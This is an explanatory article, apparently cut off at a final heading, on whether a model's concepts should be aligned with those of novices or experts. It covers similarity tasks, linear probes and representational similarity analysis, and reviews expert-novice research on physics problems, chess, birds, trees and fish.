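# Should a model's concepts match those of novices, experts or neither?

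## What is representational alignment, and why does it matter which people are matched?

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar and different. The systems may be two people, a human brain and a monkey's, two neural networks, or a neural network and some group of people. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study it, under many names. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) sort the work by aim. Some researchers only measure how well two systems match, some build a common space in which to compare them, and some change one system to bring it closer to the other.

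Researchers who compare a model with people, or train it towards people's judgments, have to choose which people to use. The people they choose are the target group. Many studies use whoever answered an online task. That may be good enough for telling a lizard from a leaf, but it is less obviously good enough for X-rays or physics problems, where experts group things differently from beginners. Muttenthaler and colleagues count this choice among the risks of representational alignment, because researchers can make it without noticing and the model may then take on the biases of the people they picked.

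### Representations and concepts

A representation is an internal state of a mind or a model that stands for an input and is used in later processing. When a neural network processes a photograph, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. One layer's activations for a photograph are a representation of that photograph, and they can serve as the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Researchers can't read a person's representations directly in this way, so they infer them from behaviour or record a partial trace of them with a brain scanner.

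A representation stands for a single case, while a concept groups many cases. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". "Knowledge" means that the concept helps to solve some task, as the concept of a beak helps a person pick out birds, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. Their practical test is transfer, which means that a second agent does better at the task after receiving the concept. The definition doesn't require a concept to have a name, so a network could hold one that no person has named.

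### Similarity judgments

Researchers usually study people's representations by asking how similar things are. Participants can rate similarity on a scale, but people use scales differently. A popular alternative is the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three pictures and picks the one that belongs least, leaving the two they consider most similar. The largest collection, reported by Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*, contains 4.70 million such judgments from 12,340 people about 1,854 everyday objects. Asking about every possible triplet would have taken 1.06 billion judgments, so the researchers fitted a model with 66 dimensions, such as "colourful" or "animal-related", that predicts the answers to triplets nobody saw.

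Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) give a network the same test in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They feed it the three pictures and compute the dot product of each pair of representations by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The pair with the largest dot product counts as the most similar, and the remaining picture is the network's odd one out. The score is the share of triplets on which the network and people agree, and guessing would give a third.

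Suppose a toy network has just two activations, one for leafy green texture and one for being an animal. A lizard gets (3, 1), a plant (3, 0) and a dog (1, 2). If similarity is measured by dot product, lizard and plant score 9, lizard and dog 5, and plant and dog 3. That makes the dog the odd one out, but most people would pick the plant. Muttenthaler and colleagues found a similar mistake in a standard image classifier, which placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of shared texture, colour or background. If the toy network's animal activation counts five times as heavily, lizard and dog rise to 13, lizard and plant stay at 9, and the plant becomes the odd one out. The network already had the relevant information but gave it too little weight.

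People also weight features differently in different contexts. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that similarity is not a distance, because people's judgments of it shift with context and can be asymmetric. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts Robert Nosofsky's 1986 reply that distances fit human judgments very well once each context gets its own weights. On that view, novices and experts could differ partly in how they weight features that both can see.

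Disagreement among people also limits how well any model can match them. Hebart and colleagues estimate that even a perfect model of the average participant would predict about 68% of individual choices. When the same person saw the same triplet of pictures again, the answers agreed about 86% of the time. That figure is probably too high, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later and people may have remembered their first answer. Still, the gap suggests that a fair part of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people rather than carelessness, even though the pictures showed ordinary objects, on which nobody is much of an expert.

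### Linear probes

Similarity judgments show how a system arranges things overall, while a linear probe tests for one named concept. The researcher labels many inputs by hand (bird or not bird), records the activations at some layer, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that predicts the label. If the sum also predicts labels for inputs held back from the fitting, the layer carries the information in a simple form. The weights define a direction in activation space, called a concept vector. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what each layer contributes, and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers.

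A probe can only find the distinctions in its labels. In 2023, Neel Nanda and co-workers studied a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. The network represented the board almost perfectly, but it encoded each stone by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, not by its colour. A researcher who tried only the first probe would have concluded that the network represented the board poorly.

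A probe's success also needs careful interpretation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts a word's grammatical category but may be detecting which word it is. Information can be present in a layer without the network using it, so Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge care about what to conclude from its presence. Some features do not lie along a single direction. For example, Lee and colleagues note that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

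### Comparing two systems

A brain scan has no unit that corresponds to, say, activation number 312 in a network layer, so the two can't be compared unit by unit. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) instead compared the distances between activity patterns. Their method, usually shortened to RSA, works as follows.

1. Choose a set of items and list every pair.
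2. For each system, record how far apart the two items of each pair are. For activations or brain scans, a common distance is 1 minus the correlation between the two response patterns, as the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, explains. For people it can come from their similarity judgments.
3. Correlate the two lists of distances.

The correlation, r, is 1 when the two lists rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises.

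In a set of four physics problems, A and B involve an incline, and C and D involve a spring. The solutions to A and C use conservation of energy, and the solutions to B and D use forces. The incline and the spring are surface features, which are visible in the problem. Energy and force belong to the deep structure, the principle that governs the solution. In this example, novices group the problems by surface features (A with B, C with D) and experts group them by principle (A with C, B with D), roughly as psychologists reported from sorting experiments. Two problems in the same group have distance 0, and all other pairs have distance 1. The last column shows a model that pairs A with D and B with C, called the crossed model here.

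| Pair | Novices | Experts | Crossed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A–C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A–D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B–D | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C–D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column has a mean of 2/3. Subtracting the mean from every entry, multiplying the novice and expert columns row by row and adding the products gives −2/3. Dividing this by the spread of the columns, 4/3, gives a correlation of r = −0.5. So a model that matches novices perfectly (r = 1) correlates at −0.5 with experts, and training it further towards novices cannot improve its match with experts. The crossed model correlates at −0.5 with both groups.

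The conflict is starker in the odd-one-out task. Of A, B and C, novices reject C, experts reject B and the crossed model rejects A. In each of the other three triplets, they again reject three different items.

Averaging everyone's judgments does not avoid the choice between novices and experts. If the two groups are equal in size, the average distance is 0.5 for the four pairs that either novices or experts put together, and 1 for A–D and B–C. A novice model and an expert model both correlate with this average at 0.5, so the score doesn't distinguish them. A model that reproduced the average exactly would score 1, but no actual person groups the problems that way. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) acknowledge the same limitation in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, which compared 491 vision models with the pooled judgments of about 1,200 people. They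 note that the pooled representation may not describe any one of those people.

The choice of items matters about as much as the choice of people. If the test had contained two incline problems that both need energy and two spring problems that both need forces, novices and experts would have produced identical lists, and any model that matched one group would have matched the other. Real data often have this flaw. In natural photographs, shape and texture go together, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that this can hide how differently people and networks recognise objects. A high score for alignment with "humans" means little unless we know that the items could have separated the groups in question.

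### What people know and what machines know

We can't tell from the crossed model's correlation of −0.5 whether the model is wrong about physics or A and D share something useful that no physicist has noticed.

Schut and colleagues describe what humans know and what a machine knows as two overlapping sets, H and M. The overlap, M∩H, is what both know, H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. They think most attempts to explain networks have tried to fit all of M into the overlap, with limited success, and that the knowledge worth having is in M−H.

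The picture is useful, but it has only one set for humans, H, and the physics example needs two, one for novices and one for experts. "Uses energy conservation" falls outside the novices' set and inside the experts'. A concept in a network may therefore look alien only because the researcher compared it with the wrong people, so it makes sense to reserve the term "machine-only concept" for one that a model uses and no human expert is known to use. The picture also blurs the distinction between what a system knows and how it arranges that knowledge. Schut and colleagues say they use "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably, yet two systems could know the same facts and arrange them differently, as the Othello network did with its stones.

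### Outputs and values are separate matters

Two systems can give the same answers from different representations. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which sort a list by quite different steps but produce the same result. A novice and an expert may likewise both get problem A right, the novice by recalling a formula for inclines. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models' judgments of sentences agreed fairly well with people's when compared directly, but substantially less well under RSA. If two systems give different answers, however, then their representations differ, or the step from representation to answer does, or both.

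The distinction between representations and outputs is not perfectly sharp, because an odd-one-out choice is itself an output. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) gave each of 77 language models 35,000 triplets and reconstructed their representations from the answers. Psychologists use the same method with people, and in both cases the underlying representations remain uncertain.

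People who share representations can still have different values. A locksmith and a burglar, for example, may group locks in the same way but want opposite things. Shared representations might, however, make values easier to state. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. Both know their materials intimately, but they would struggle to tell each other what they care about or to draw the same lesson from an experiment they watched together.

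### Three purposes

Researchers want models to match people for at least three reasons, one of which is performance. If people represent the world accurately, a model that starts from their groupings may need fewer examples to learn something new and may perform better on unfamiliar data. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained vision models towards human judgments for this reason.

Alignment also matters for communication. Conversation tends to fail when two people mean different things by a word, and a model that explains an incline problem in terms of energy will be little help to a student who sees only the incline.

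The third is oversight, people's ability to judge, correct and stop what a model does. An overseer cannot check every case, so after approving how the model handles problem A, they must guess which other problems it will handle the same way. A novice would guess problem B, while an expert would guess problem C.

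## How do experts organise a subject differently from novices?

The physics example with inclines and springs simplifies an experiment from the University of Pittsburgh. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) compared eight advanced physics PhD students, treated as experts, with eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics.

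### Sorting physics problems

Each participant received 24 textbook problems on separate cards and grouped them by how they would solve them. They had no pencil or paper, so they could not work out the answers. Afterwards they sorted the cards again and explained their groups.

The PhD students and undergraduates looked similar on most measures. The PhD students made 8.4 groups on average and the undergraduates 8.6, and both produced nearly the same groups when they sorted the problems a second time. The PhD students were slower, taking 45 seconds a problem compared with 30, perhaps because working out the principle behind a problem takes longer than noticing that it involves a pulley.

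The contents of the groups differed much more. Chi and colleagues counted 20 distinct categories that more than one expert or more than one novice used, and only five of them were used by both experts and novices. The PhD students' largest categories were Newton's second law, energy, momentum and angular motion. The undergraduates' largest were angular motion, springs, inclined planes, and velocity and acceleration. Seven of the eight undergraduates put one incline problem with another incline problem, while six of the eight PhD students put it with a spring problem, because conservation of energy solves both. Even so, two PhD students had a category for springs and two undergraduates had one for momentum.

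In a second study, Chi and colleagues used 20 new problems in which surface features varied roughly independently of the physical laws needed to solve them. Two of these problems describe the same man lowering himself on a rope that runs over a pulley to a hanging block. In one, the solver uses forces to find the tension in the rope, and in the other, the solver uses energy to find how fast the man hits the ground.

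A novice grouped four physics problems together because each had a hanging block, although two are solved using forces and two using energy. He also labelled two problems "conservation of energy" because their wording mentioned energy, when both required conservation of momentum. A graduate student sorted by physical law but classified four problems differently from the researchers. A professor, who had already thought through the solutions for another task, differed from them on one.

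A fourth-year physics student sorted problems in a way that fell between the novice's and the expert's. Like an expert, he separated spring problems that need energy from those that need forces. But he also split the force problems by whether they involved pulleys, springs or inclines. He seems to have learned the principles while still relying partly on the objects. Chi and colleagues read this as a stage on the way to expertise, but they tested only one person at each level, so we can't tell how many students pass through it.

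### How well the contrast holds up

Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people to judge whether mechanics problems would have similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on principles, though surface similarity clearly hurt their performance. Novices relied mostly on surface features but used principles under some conditions. Among novices with the same amount of experience, those who relied more on principles grouped problems more like experts and scored higher in problem solving. This is a correlation, and stronger students may do both better. Still, it suggests that years of study only roughly predict how someone organises a subject.

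Three decades after the original study, Mason and Singh (2011), in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, gave a similar task to 403 students in three large introductory classes, 21 graduate students and seven professors. Mason and Singh wrote most of the problems themselves, because only seven of the original ones survive. They counted a category as good if it was based on a physical principle. Given the same set of problems, students in a calculus-based course put 34.4% of them into good categories, compared with 18.7% for students in an algebra-based course.

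The graduate students did better than the calculus students, but the two groups overlapped heavily. The professors were well ahead of both, and the gap between them and the graduate students was larger than the gap between the two student groups. So if Chi and colleagues had tested more professors in 1981, the PhD students who served as their experts might have looked like an intermediate group.

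The novices also differed. None of the eight undergraduates in 1981 used Newton's second law, energy or linear kinematics as a category. On the seven surviving problems, Mason and Singh found that 18% of an algebra-based class used Newton's second law, 31% used energy and 44% used linear kinematics. They find the difference hard to explain, even allowing for the small number of volunteers in 1981. Those volunteers may have forgotten some of their physics, whereas the later students were taking the course at the time.

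Interviews also showed that students who used a surface label had not necessarily missed the principle. One student had filed a problem under "friction" because so many problems involve forces that he found "force" too vague. The professors also made categories for friction and tension, but they usually treated these as secondary and filed the problem under a law of physics as well.

The results of a sorting study depend heavily on which problems it uses. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) describes an earlier replication by G. Henry Veldhuis with 94 introductory students, five intermediate students and 20 professors. Veldhuis could draw no conclusion from two sets of ordinary textbook problems, one of which imitated the original set. Two other sets crossed surface features with principles. The professors sorted these by principle,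 while the novices sorted them in a more complicated way than by surface features alone.

Wolf and colleagues asked 18 professors and 23 novices to sort 50 problems. In a dissertation on the same data, *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, Wolf (2012) searched for smaller sets that would tell the two groups apart. A surprisingly small set was enough if the problems came from many chapters, required different solution procedures and were easy. Wolf calls choosing problems this way "rigging" the cards. A rigged set is a reasonable way to test whether a difference exists, but it will exaggerate how often the difference matters on ordinary problems.

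Published studies probably make the contrast look more reliable than it is. Wolf informally surveyed physics-education researchers and learned that most attempts to repeat the experiment fail and that the failures go unpublished. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) still calls the task "notoriously difficult to replicate".

Wolf and colleagues also found that some people made a few large piles and others made many small ones, a difference that had little to do with physics. This habit accounted for the most variation, and expertise for the second most. This may be partly because the researchers measured the distance between two people essentially by counting the pairs of problems that one person put together and the other did not.

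Suppose one professor puts ten energy problems in a single pile, and another splits them into two piles of five. The first groups 45 pairs of problems together and the second groups only 20 of those, so they disagree on 25 pairs even though both sorted by energy. Someone who mixed the second professor's problems as thoroughly as possible into two new piles of five would disagree with that professor on only 24. A researcher who compares a model with people by counting such pairs could easily mistake a preference for big piles for a difference in knowledge.

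Together, the replications support a difference on average, at least between professors and beginners, but not a sharp division between experts and novices. The evidence is strongest when surface features and principles would group the material differently.

### What experts notice in a problem

Sorting shows which problems experts group together, but not how they decide that a problem about a block and a spring belongs under "conservation of energy". To find out, Chi and colleagues asked two physicists and two students with A grades in mechanics to think aloud about how they would approach the 20 crossed problems.

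In one problem, a block falls onto a spring, and the solver must find the spring's maximum compression. One physicist suspected after reading the first phrase that conservation of energy would apply. She then checked that the problem had a clear "before" and "after" and that no energy was lost, and decided to equate the block's energy at the top with the energy stored in the spring.

One student associated the falling block with F = Mg and the spring with F = −kx. Both formulas contain an F, so he set them equal. That gives the compression at which the block could rest on the spring. A falling block is still moving at that point, and the maximum compression is at least twice as large.

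The students said they had been guided by features like friction, gravity and pulleys. The physicists named features like "before and after situation" and "no external force", which are seldom stated in a problem. Chi and colleagues call these second-order features, because experts have to derive them from what is stated. Only "spring" appeared on both lists. But when eight novices and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, they chose much the same words, and the graduate students' choices were mostly a subset of the novices'. Experts and novices seem to start from similar information, but experts infer more from it.

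Experts also associate a category of problem with a method for solving it. Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about inclined-plane problems. One novice talked about the angle, the mass of the block and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy and said when each applies, then described much the same surface features as the novice.

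Other sciences show a similar pattern. *Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models* (Kessler, Proske and colleagues, 2023) cites sorting studies in chemistry and biology in which people with more training paid more attention to underlying relations. It also describes an experiment in which advanced science students sorted events by causal pattern, such as a chain or a common cause, even when the events came from economics.

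But people can recognise a causal pattern without being able to use it. In their own experiment, with 183 people, Kessler and colleagues trained some participants to recognise causal patterns and gave some a tutorial on how systems with those patterns behave. The participants then had to work out how a simulated system worked and control it. Trained participants who had learned to sort by causal pattern were better than the control group at working out the system, but they were better at controlling it only if they had also taken the tutorial. A model could likewise group cases as experts do and still lack the knowledge that makes the grouping useful to them.

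### Chunks and relations in chess

Chess players have numerical ratings, so researchers can measure skill more precisely than in physics. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for a few seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, who then rebuilt them from memory. Wolf reports that in this line of research, an expert who sees a position from a real game with about 25 pieces for 5 to 10 seconds typically puts back about 90% of the pieces correctly, while a novice puts back 20–25%.

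Chase and Simon attributed the difference to chunking. People can hold only a few items in short-term memory, but one item can be a chunk, a group of pieces that a player has seen many times, such as a king behind its usual row of pawns. If an expert and a novice can each hold six items, the novice remembers six pieces, while an expert whose chunks contain four pieces on average remembers 24.

If this explanation is right, experts should do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, because they will find few familiar groups. In Chase and Simon's experiment, the master did no better than the beginner on random boards. But in 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed later experiments and found that strong players usually keep a small advantage even there. Many accounts, including Wolf's, therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that experts lose their advantage. The small advantage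 fits the chunking account, because a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance and a player who knows more patterns will recognise more of them.

Chunks also change which pieces a player sees as belonging together. If a bishop in one corner and a knight on the far side of the board attack the same square, an expert may see them as a pair, while a novice sees two distant pieces. Leone, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2014), in *The geometry of expertise*, looked for signs of this in online games. They compared 175,000 fast games by players rated above 1900 with 175,000 by players rated between 1000 and 1400.

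Weaker players more often replied with a piece that started within about 3.5 squares of where their opponent's piece had just landed, while stronger players more often replied with one farther away. Weaker players also moved the same piece twice in a row more often. Both results held up in slower games.

The differences were small. Moves are also indirect evidence of what a player sees, because a strong player may notice the nearby reply and reject it. Players in each group played only each other, so the two groups faced different positions, and weaker players may have had more nearby threats to answer. The results fit the idea that experts organise the board by function, but they also fit more ordinary explanations.

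Costantino, Gunay and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of learning on the Representational Geometry of Skilled Chess Players*, scanned the brains of 20 chess experts and 20 novices during a chess task. They compared patterns of brain activity using representational similarity analysis (RSA) and other methods, and did the same for artificial neural networks. They report that a linear probe would find the features that mattered for the task more easily in experts' brain activity than in novices', particularly at later stages of processing. They report the same change in networks with chess expertise.

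These are conference results, so they deserve less weight than results from a full paper. They also don't show whether experts' brains contain information that novices' lack, or the same information in a more accessible form.

### Finer distinctions

Experts also divide a subject more finely. Most people who see a picture of a robin call it a bird, and they confirm that it is a bird faster than they confirm that it is an animal or a robin. Psychologists call this middle level of description the basic level. In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested whether experts have the same basic level as novices. Each experiment included 12 dog experts and 12 birdwatchers, all with at least ten years of experience, and each group served as novices in the other's subject.

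Participants first listed the characteristics of various animals. Outside their own subject, they listed many characteristics for "dog" or "bird" but added few for a particular breed or species. In their own subject, they added almost as many for the breed or species as they had listed for "dog" or "bird". About three quarters of the characteristics they gave for a breed or species applied to no other breed or species on the list, so the experts were adding ways to tell similar animals apart.

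The researchers then measured how quickly people could confirm that a picture matched a name. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

| Participants | Pictures | Specific name, such as "robin" or "beagle" | General name, "bird" or "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts | Dogs | 608 | 630 |
| Dog experts | Birds | 824 | 737 |
| Birdwatchers | Birds | 635 | 616 |
| Birdwatchers | Dogs | 731 | 638 |

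Experts took about 90 milliseconds longer to confirm the specific name than the general one outside their own subject, but this difference nearly disappeared within it. They still had the general category and were no slower to use it. Tanaka and Taylor conclude that the basic level had not changed and that the finer categories had become about as easy to use.

When asked to name pictures, birdwatchers used the specific name for 74% of birds, but dog experts used it for only 40% of dogs. Tanaka and Taylor point out that identifying species is most of what birdwatchers do, whereas dog experts tend to train, groom or breed one or two breeds. Only one of their dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures.

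Experts do not always draw sharper boundaries between categories than novices do. Tanaka and Taylor mention a 1984 study in which the diagnostic categories of expert clinical psychologists overlapped more than those of novices. The two researchers suggest that abstract categories may develop differently from categories of visible objects.

### What changes with expertise

A model can fall short of experts in several ways, some easier to fix than others. It may represent the right features but give them the wrong weight. The student who chose "friction" over "force" knew about both, and professors also noticed friction but treated it as secondary. Rescaling the features such a model already represents could bring it closer to experts, as with the toy network and its lizard.

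Rescaling a model's existing features can't add a missing one. The two problems about the man on the rope contain the same objects, so a model that represented only the objects would treat the problems as identical, whatever weights it used. To separate them as a physicist does, it would have to represent what the solver needs to find in each problem and work out which law to use.

A similarity test can also miss finer distinctions. If a researcher asked which of a robin, a sparrow and a dog was the odd one out, a birdwatcher and a beginner would both choose the dog. The researcher would need to show three birds to have a chance of telling the birdwatcher from the beginner.

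Experts also relate ideas in ways that suit their work, and the most advanced grouping is not always the most useful. Wolf describes a study in which 47 first-year students and four staff members sorted 65 pieces of knowledge about electricity and magnetism. Students who had done well in the course tended to group whatever they needed for one type of standard problem. The staff grouped the same material by principles and processes, in a hierarchy that suits more advanced physics. The good students' arrangement may well be more useful for solving standard problems.

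The same could happen between two experts. Tanaka and Taylor expect ichthyologists and sport fishermen to know different things about fish because their goals differ.

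## Do experts agree with one another?

The professors who sorted physics problems shared a discipline and, mostly, a purpose, but people who know trees equally well may do quite different things with them. In 1997 Douglas Medin, Elizabeth Lynch, John Coley and Scott Atran reported a study of tree experts from the Chicago area. The experts included taxonomists, who mainly did research and teaching, landscapers, who chose trees to suit a site, and parks maintenance workers, who planted, pruned and removed trees.

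### Three kinds of tree expert

In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) gave each of 24 experts cards naming 48 tree species and asked them to group the ones that "go together by nature". The experts then merged their groups into larger ones and split them into smaller ones, which gave each expert a hierarchy. The researchers measured the distance between two species by how far up the hierarchy their branches met.

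The experts agreed fairly well, and most of their groups were botanical. The taxonomists made no groups based on use, but the landscapers made many, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. The maintenance workers' main group of this kind was "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of upkeep.

*Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, by Medin, Ross and colleagues, reports correlations of 0.37 to 0.85 between these groupings and scientific taxonomy, depending on the kind of expert. Lynch and colleagues report 0.97 for the taxonomists, so the two papers presumably use different calculations.

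Lynch and colleagues also asked 24 experts and 20 undergraduates to rate how good an example of a tree each species was. Neither group's ratings fit the assumption, held by many psychologists, that the best example of a natural category is its most average member. The undergraduates mostly favoured the species they were familiar with (r = 0.88). An exception was their top choice, the Amur maple, which few of them had heard of and which the experts ranked 46th of 48. The undergraduates probably assumed that any maple would be much like the maples they knew.

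The experts rated tall species highly and weedy ones low. White oak, sugar maple and bur oak ranked highest. The eastern cottonwood was the tallest tree on the list, at 88 feet, but ranked only 29th, probably because many experts considered it a weed. Weediness matters to people who have to clean up after trees, but height is harder to explain, since the experts rarely mentioned shade. Lynch and colleagues suggest that height may matter because it distinguishes trees from other plants.

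Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, asked the three kinds of expert which of two imaginary diseases was likely to affect more other kinds of tree. In one question, the first disease affected eastern white pine and weeping willow, and the second affected white birch and river birch. Taxonomists and landscapers usually chose the disease found in the more varied pair of trees, while maintenance workers usually chose the one found in the more similar pair. Nearly all the maintenance workers picked the birch disease, often arguing that birches are widely planted and very susceptible, which gives a disease more chances to spread. Neither answer is obviously wrong, since a disease found in two very different trees might well be widespread too.

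| Task | Taxonomists | Landscapers | Maintenance workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups based on use | None | Most | Mainly "weed trees" |
| What made a species a good example of a tree | Tall, not weedy | Tall, not weedy | Not weedy, and to a lesser extent similar to other trees |
| Chose the disease of the more varied pair | 86% | 71% | 27% |

Which experts agree depends on the task. The maintenance workers sorted trees more like the taxonomists than the landscapers did, but the landscapers were closer to the taxonomists in how they reasoned about disease.

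Medin and colleagues report that, in a reasoning task from the 1997 study, the best predictor of the landscapers' answers was the maintenance workers' sorting of the trees, rather than the landscapers' own. The landscapers could group trees by use and still reason about them botanically.

### Same practice, different organisation

In 1989 James Boster and Jeffrey Johnson reported that fishermen's groupings of ocean fish agreed less with scientific taxonomy than novices' groupings did. Medin and colleagues suggest that the fishermen may have been drawing on what they knew about catching and using fish. Novices who have only a fish's appearance to go on may match the taxonomists fairly well, because related fish tend to look alike.

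Medin and colleagues propose that expertise makes people group things more scientifically when their goals follow the divisions of scientific taxonomy. Birdwatchers want to identify species, and expert birdwatchers group birds more scientifically than novices do. Landscapers' goals do not follow the taxonomy's divisions. On this account, experts with the same goals and activities should organise a subject in the same way.

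To test this, the researchers compared two groups of experienced anglers in north central Wisconsin: Menominee, a Native American people, and European Americans from the same area, whom the researchers call the majority culture. Both groups had fished for about 40 years on average, in the same kinds of water and mostly for the same species with the same methods. The Menominee cared more about fishing for food, and the European Americans cared more about fishing for sport.

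In the first experiment, 16 Menominee and 16 majority-culture anglers sorted 44 kinds of fish into groups and explained their choices. Their hierarchies were broadly similar, but their explanations differed. Menominee anglers gave ecological reasons, such as living in rivers, for 40% of their groups, compared with 6% for majority-culture anglers, who more often referred to biological families or physical features. Majority-culture anglers also tended to put trout with other desirable fish, while Menominee anglers put them near other river fish.

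The two groups' average sortings matched scientific taxonomy almost equally well, with correlations of 0.60 for the Menominee and 0.62 for the majority culture. A researcher with only those two scores could easily have concluded that the groups organised fish in the same way.

In the second experiment, anglers judged how 21 of the species affect one another, considering 420 possible effects in about an hour. Menominee anglers reported an effect in 62% of cases and majority-culture anglers in 46%. The two groups knew the same basic food chains, but the Menominee more often described effects in both directions. Majority-culture anglers would mention that northern pike eat walleyes, for example, but not that a large walleye may eat a small pike.

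The majority-culture anglers may not have known about these extra relations, or they may have known but not thought of them quickly. To try to separate the two explanations, Medin and colleagues asked people to group fish by shared habitat, so that everyone had to use ecological knowledge. The difference between the groups disappeared. They also repeated 34 of the earlier questions after about a year, allowing about 30 seconds for each instead of 6 to 10. The majority-culture anglers now reported 29.3 relations on average, up from 17.3. The Menominee average rose only from 28.3 to 32.6, and the remaining gap between the groups was not statistically reliable.

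The researchers conclude that the groups had much the same knowledge but differed in which parts of it came to mind easily. The habitat experiment supports this well, at least for knowledge of where fish live. The slower questions are weaker evidence because they began as a filler task in another interview, the participants were not all the same people, and some may have thought about the questions in the intervening year. With only 14 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a modest difference in knowledge.

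Still, the first experiment alone would have been misleading about what the majority-culture anglers knew. A model's similarity judgments could mislead in the same way, since the model may be able to use a relation when a question requires it, even if that relation doesn't affect its similarity judgments.

### Does expertise bring cultures together?

Other evidence suggests expertise can matter more than culture. In 2002 Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues compared American bird experts, American undergraduates and Itza' Maya, who live in the Guatemalan rainforest and know its wildlife well. The American experts grouped birds more as the Itza' did than as the undergraduates did. They also used causal and ecological reasoning, as the Itza' commonly did, whereas the undergraduates relied mainly on similarity.

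This is compatible with the Wisconsin results, because two groups of experts can be closer to each other than either is to novices and still differ consistently. The Itza' and the Americans continued to reason differently about songbirds, which play different roles in their cultures. Lynch and colleagues describe a related finding by Atran, in which American students considered small perching birds the truest examples of a bird, while the Itza' chose turkeys, explaining that the wild turkey was beautiful and had tasty meat.

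Expertise also explained only some of the differences in Wisconsin. Medin and colleagues also gave the sorting task to less experienced anglers. Among majority-culture anglers, experts gave biological or physical reasons for 62% of their groups and less experienced anglers for 41%. Menominee anglers were about equally likely to give ecological reasons whether or not they were experts. That suggests the ecological emphasis comes from something other than expertise, although the study can't show exactly what. Medin and colleagues suspect that Menominee ideas about balance and reciprocity in nature encourage people to notice certain relations.

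### Experts change relations with the question

Even a single expert may relate things in more than one way. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, describes a 2003 study in which Patrick Shafto and John Coley compared commercial fishermen with undergraduates. Participants learned that two sea creatures shared either "a property called theta" or "a disease called theta" and then chose which other creatures would also have it.

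The undergraduates relied on similarity for both the unnamed property and the disease. The fishermen relied on it for the unnamed property, but for the disease they used their knowledge of food chains. They were more likely than average to extend the disease to creatures that preyed on the infected ones, but not to creatures that the infected ones ate. This makes sense if eating a sick animal can spread the disease.

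A similarity matrix, a table with one number for each pair of items, can't represent this pattern. Suppose a fisherman learns that herring have some property and has to decide whether sardines, which resemble herring, or cod, which eat herring, are more likely to share it. He might choose sardines for an unnamed property and cod for a disease. A fixed matrix must put herring closer to one or the other, so it will get one of the answers wrong.

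Giving each context its own feature weights, as Nosofsky proposed, could fix that problem, but it would not make distance depend on direction. The distance from herring to cod equals the distance from cod to herring under any weights, while the fishermen's answers depended on which of the two was infected first. To reproduce those answers, a model would need something like a food web and a way to determine when it is relevant.

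People with specialised knowledge can find the instruction to judge "similarity" unclear. Medin and colleagues have found that people other than undergraduates, when asked to sort by similarity, typically reply "similar in what respects?" and then sort inconsistently. That is one reason they ask people to group things that go together by nature. *Respects for Similarity* (1993) argues that the comparison itself systematically determines which respects count. If so, similarity judgments are not arbitrary, but an expert may still use different respects in different comparisons.

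Experts' judgments also depend on how long they have to think. Coley and colleagues asked musicians and composers to judge arguments such as "Bach and Bob Marley use technique X, so all composers do". Anyone who relies on the general similarity of composers' styles should find some of these arguments strong and others weak. Experts who had at least 15 seconds to think rated the strong arguments 4.18 and the weak ones 3.53 on a seven-point scale, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Other experts, who were asked to answer quickly and could do so after 3 seconds, rated them 4.24 and 3.02, much as novices did.

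These groups had only 11 experts each, so the first difference may be real but too small to detect. Still, the result fits the idea that experts fall back on general similarity when they have little time. A quick online odd-one-out task could therefore make experts look more like novices than they do at work.

### Fitting a model to one expert

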